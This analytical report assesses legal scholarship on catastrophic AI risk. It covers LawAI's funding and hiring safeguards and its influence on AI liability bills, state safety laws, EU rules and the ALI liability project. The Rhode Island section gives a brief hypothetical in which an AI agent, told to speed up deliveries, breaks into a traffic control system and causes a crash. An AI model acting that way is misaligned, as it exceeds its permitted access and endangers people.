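Martínez and Winter concluded that legal longtermism is common sense and even "a democratic mandate", partly because a separate survey of more than 1,000 American adults gave similar results. That goes much too far, because respondents could give future people a high score without saying whether they would accept higher taxes, slower growth or fewer protections for anyone else. Academics who already cared about the far future may also have been more willing to answer.

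About 84 per cent of respondents thought law could help protect the long-term future from climate change, but only 56 per cent thought so for AI, the lowest figure for any of the risks covered. The difference is understandable, because climate law already had treaties, agencies and court cases by then, while AI law had very little. The 2022 results showed sympathy for the field's goals but much less confidence that law could help with AI, its main subject. They did not show whether a typical law professor would vote to hire someone who works on AI risk. Opinion may have changed a lot since, but nobody appears to have repeated the survey.

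### Does philanthropic money steer the research?

Calo's remark about donations and "the language of longtermism" points to a problem that can arise even when scholars are honest. If donors pay for work on extinction, scholars who need money have a reason to describe their work in those terms. The field is open to this criticism because LawAI depends on donors and several of its members have long-standing ties to effective altruism.

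LawAI makes unusually detailed promises to its academic fellows. Outside funders may not influence which fellows it hires, and may not direct or veto what they write. Fellows choose their own questions, methods and conclusions, can publish without LawAI's approval, and may criticise LawAI and its funders. LawAI also does consulting for governments, non-profits and companies, but fellows need not take part and can ask for complete separation from it. Fellows must sign a confidentiality and intellectual property agreement, but it doesn't cover their scholarship unless that contains confidential information.

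These promises deal well with a donor who dislikes a draft, but they do much less about selection. LawAI chooses fellows partly by how well their interests match its own. It expects AI to change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it considers whether a candidate's research suits changes of that size. Suppose that 30 out of 100 young scholars share this expectation and that LawAI hires only from those 30. Even if every fellow wrote honestly, their articles would misrepresent what young scholars as a group think.

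LawAI also discloses that some of its employees have donated to it and may influence hiring, so the ban applies only to external funders. A fellow who hopes for a third year of funding or a later job at LawAI might hesitate to attack its central assumptions, since they would be risking much more than a tenured professor would.

Universities have similar problems. Weil told AXRP that the funders of much law and economics research tend to have right-wing political goals, and law schools also choose colleagues whose interests they share. But a law school has dozens of professors who disagree with one another, while LawAI has one mission. LawAI welcomes conservative legal thought and critical legal studies, a left-wing tradition that treats law as an expression of power, and hiring people from both would help.

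LawAI could offer better evidence by hiring someone who doubts that AI will be transformative, or by publicly supporting a fellow who concludes that a favoured proposal would do more harm than good. The programme is too new to have done either. Until it does, a hiring committee can reasonably treat a LawAI fellow's choice of subject as partly LawAI's, and judge the fellow's arguments as it would anyone else's.

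## Has the scholarship influenced courts, legislatures or regulators?

Members of the field have advised governments in the United States and Europe, but there is little evidence so far that their advice changed a law. Influence is harder to document than participation, which people announce, because the law might have turned out the same without their advice.

### How an article can become law

Weil described the main ways scholarship can change the law on AXRP in April 2024. Professors persuade other professors, who write articles that lawyers can cite when they ask a judge to change the law. Lawyers can also raise the arguments themselves as soon as a suitable case comes up. Legislators can pass a statute, and in some states, including California, campaigners can put a proposal to the voters. Weil was already talking to state legislators, and he offered to advise anyone who wanted to try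 a ballot initiative in California. Professors can also advise the agencies that write detailed rules, or work with the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body whose guidance judges often follow.

Weil was mildly optimistic that courts would apply strict liability to some AI systems, because they could do so under an existing category, but he thought they were unlikely to change the rules on punitive damages. Courts hadn't followed Steven Shavell of Harvard and Mitchell Polinsky of Stanford, whom Weil called "much more prestigious people than I am", when they argued decades earlier that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes a lawsuit. Under their proposal, if only one victim in four sues, that victim should receive four times the loss.

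He was also pessimistic about legislatures. Statutes that make it easier to sue "almost never happen", he said, and what politicians call tort reform nearly always makes suing harder. But he thought AI might be an exception, because a legislature seriously considering a ban on training large models might see liability as the moderate option.

### Have courts used the articles?

Courts have had little opportunity to use the field's work. Most of the dozen lawsuits over general-purpose models that Ramakrishnan lists began in the second half of 2025. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle five of the cases against them, including the Florida suit over a teenager's suicide, and settlements give other courts no ruling to follow.

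It is unclear whether any judge has relied on one of the field's articles. A citation alone would be weak evidence of influence, because judges often cite scholarship for background or to support a decision they would have reached anyway. An opinion that adopted a rule from an article and gave the article's reasons for it would be much stronger evidence.

### Bills that would widen liability

Weil's ideas have come closest to a legislative test in Rhode Island, where legislators introduced matching House and Senate bills in early 2025 to make AI developers liable for harm to people who weren't using the system. The General Assembly's announcement quotes Weil calling the measure "balanced" and "innovation-friendly", which shows that he supported it but not that he wrote it.

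According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, the Senate bill could hold a developer liable even if the developer had taken considerable care. Suppose a firm tells its AI agent to speed up deliveries, and the agent breaks into a traffic control system and causes a crash. The injured driver wouldn't have to show that the developer was careless, only that a person who did the same thing would have acted negligently or intentionally. The developer could still escape liability if the user was at fault, or if the system had met the standard of care that applies to people doing the same task.

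The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), which represents 6,280 businesses, opposed the House bill. A House committee held the bill "for further study" on 11 February (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), which stops a bill unless the committee returns to it. A Senate committee did the same with the Senate version on 18 March.

Four representatives introduced a new version of the bill, H 8052, in February 2026 (Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, 2026). According to BillTrack50's summary (2026), a developer would not be liable for a "capabilities failure", in which the system performed worse than expected but did nothing negligent or intentional. The committee again held the bill for further study, on 26 March.

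Gilrein (2026), testifying for the technology industry group TechNet, told the committee that the bill would make Rhode Island "a national outlier" and remove the incentive to invest in safety. The argument about incentives is weak because a developer that pays for accidents still saves money by preventing them. The warning about being an outlier probably worries legislators in a small state more.

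These bills were also less ambitious than Weil's full plan. The business coalition described the 2025 House bill as imposing strict liability for actual harm to non-users, whereas Weil's most unusual idea is to make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened.

Liability bills about more familiar harms have done better. Ramakrishnan lists several of those in the table below. AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* covers the New York bill, and Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* covers the federal bill.

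| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously | Enacted in 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots | Enacted in 2025 |
| Michigan SB 760 | Would let minors harmed by companion chatbots sue, including for punitive damages | Proposed in 2025 |
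| Federal AI LEAD Act | Would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers and deployers | Introduced in September 2025 |
| New York S7263 | Would let users sue when a chatbot gives harmful professional advice | Committee vote in March 2026 |
| Rhode Island S 358 and H 5224 | Would make developers liable to injured non-users | Held for further study in 2025 |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Similar, with a defence for capabilities failures | Held for further study in March 2026 |

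California passed two such statutes in one year, so Weil's "almost never" now looks too pessimistic for AI in general. But Ramakrishnan finds that legislatures have mostly been concerned with harms such as chatbot-induced suicides. The law firm alert *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* also focuses on topics such as deepfakes, AI companions and health care. News reports of deaths probably did more to prompt these bills than scholarly articles about catastrophe.

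AB 316 could still matter in a catastrophe. Some critics fear that companies will blame the AI agent, and the measure would stop a developer sued in California from doing so.

### Safety laws in California and New York

Law professors also joined the debate over SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard publicly supported it in August 2024, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The governor vetoed it the following month.

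The governor then asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. One of its three leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had taught law at Stanford. In April 2025, LawAI sent the group comments on definitions, whistleblower protection, and liability and insurance, and recommended substantive changes. LawAI later wrote that it was satisfied with the final report, which came out in June.

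LawAI might have been satisfied because the group took its advice, or because LawAI already agreed with most of the report. Finding out would require comparing the draft and final versions with everyone else's comments.

Later that year California enacted SB 53, which requires frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and AI Law Wiki's *United States State Legislation* records that amendments to it became law in March 2026. Both statutes are close to what many scholars in the field want, but that doesn't prove the scholarship influenced them. Winter and Bullock, for instance, published their case for reporting duties in 2026, after California had adopted some.

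The statutes could also strengthen lawsuits, according to Mark Geistfeld, who leads the ALI's project on AI liability. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), he points out that the public normally learns about a company's precautions only through litigation. If one developer discloses that it filters requests for help with dangerous viruses, and a rival's unfiltered model helps someone make one, victims could cite the filter as a precaution the rival should have taken. This would partly solve the problem Weil sees in negligence law, that plaintiffs often can't name a precaution the developer missed.

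### The federal fight over state laws

In June 2025 the US Senate was considering a budget bill with a provision that would have discouraged or blocked state regulation of AI for years. LawAI argued that the provision raised serious problems under the Byrd Rule, which lets senators object to parts of a budget bill that have little to do with the budget. It briefed congressional staff, its memos circulated widely, and by its own account it became a "go-to advisor" on questions from broadband funding to the risk of lawsuits against states.

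The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by voting 99 to 1 for an amendment, not through a ruling under the Byrd Rule. State officials and child safety groups had also campaigned against the measure. LawAI probably helped the moratorium's opponents understand the bill, but a legal memo is unlikely to have decided such a lopsided vote.

LawAI had less success that autumn. In November it published an analysis questioning the legal basis of a leaked executive order targeting state AI laws, and its staff discussed the order with several news organisations. President Trump signed an order the next month. The analysis might still help states that challenge federal action in court.

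### Advice to the European Union

Christoph Winter's work on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the best-documented case of a scholar in the field helping with rules on catastrophic risk. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Winter advised the European AI Office on legal questions while others drafted the Safety and Security chapter, which the Office published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code.

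A legal adviser can make a difference to a document like this. For example, if a drafter proposed a duty that the AI Act didn't support, a company could challenge it, and a good lawyer would suggest wording that was easier to defend. But LawAI's account doesn't identify any passage that Winter changed. He clearly took part and plausibly had some effect, but people outside the drafting process can't easily tell how much.

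Winter also spoke to a special committee of the European Parliament that month. He recommended that the EU require law-following AI and strengthen the AI Office. He said the office's annual budget was smaller than the €190 million pay package Meta had reportedly offered one researcher.

LawAI reports the testimony but doesn't report any law that resulted from it. A special committee can make recommendations but can't pass legislation, so an invitation to address one is only an early step. The former LawAI researchers now at the AI Office may have more influence, because they can help apply the rules every day.

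### The American Law Institute project

The ALI offers legal scholars an unusually direct way to reach judges. Its best-known works are restatements, which summarise the rules that American courts have developed. They aren't law, but *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that people often treat them almost like statutes. In Geistfeld's example, section 402A of an earlier restatement launched modern strict liability for defective products in about 14 pages. By the 1990s, so many courts had decided cases on the subject that the ALI needed more than 300 pages to restate it.

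The ALI's Council approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. Geistfeld traces it to a conference that RAND and Carnegie held in Palo Alto after ChatGPT came out. The organisers worried that AI companies weren't taking safety seriously enough and assumed that no rules would apply to them until Congress acted. Geistfeld and a few other tort scholars told them that victims could already sue. He then developed a proposal with Carnegie and people from the industry. Concern about catastrophe therefore helped start the project, though its subject is much wider.

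Geistfeld leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* with Ketan Ramakrishnan, and about 60 advisers comment on their drafts. The project page lists judges, law professors, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It does not list Weil, but it does list Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, Ryan Calo, who has long criticised talk of an AI apocalypse, and Chinmayi Sharma, who helped build AI safety law.

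The ALI is writing principles instead of a restatement because courts have decided too few AI cases to restate. The drafters are working out how existing tort rules should apply to AI. For example, they have to decide when software counts as a product, which can bring stricter liability, and when it counts as a service. They also have to divide responsibility between the company that trains a model and the companies that build on it. Only the company that trains the model can choose the original training data, but a company that runs the finished system may be better able to monitor how people use it.

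Geistfeld doesn't want to invent rules from scratch. He expects that the ALI's members would object to such rules and that judges would have no reason to defer to them. The project is therefore poorly suited to proposals that depart sharply from current law.

It will probably address catastrophic harm indirectly. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* gives the scope as bodily injury and property damage. That would cover deaths from an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, but not the loss of political freedom that some scholars count as a catastrophe. Geistfeld does discuss large dangers, arguing for instance that developers can foresee someone asking a model how to build a biological weapon and should install filters to prevent it.

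The project doesn't appear to include special rules for uninsurable risk, though only ALI members and participants can read the drafts. A separate restatement on remedies covers punitive damages, which Weil wants to use to address that risk. The ALI approved that restatement in May 2026 after seven years of work, according to *ALI approves the "Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Remedies"* (2026).

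*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, explains to developers and policymakers how American tort law would apply to catastrophic harm.

But both drafters doubt that broad strict liability is a good idea. Geistfeld expects to need it only for particular problems, such as cases where nobody can establish how a model reached its decision. The ALI could therefore make Weil's main proposal harder to achieve by giving judges respected guidance that favours negligence in most cases.

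Law-following AI fits the project better. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, and suggests one test of a malfunction could be whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it. That would give developers a reason to build law-following agents even if no legislature required them.

The American Law Institute's project was still at an early stage in late 2026. The advisers were at first lukewarm about the line between products and services, and the drafters revised it. The Institute held an online meeting about a draft on 26 June and scheduled another, in Philadelphia, for 30 October. Each part must then go to the Council and to a members' vote at an annual meeting. Geistfeld expects the whole project to take "easily a decade", which would put the finished volume in the mid-2030s. He also expects courts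 to start citing preliminary drafts well before then.
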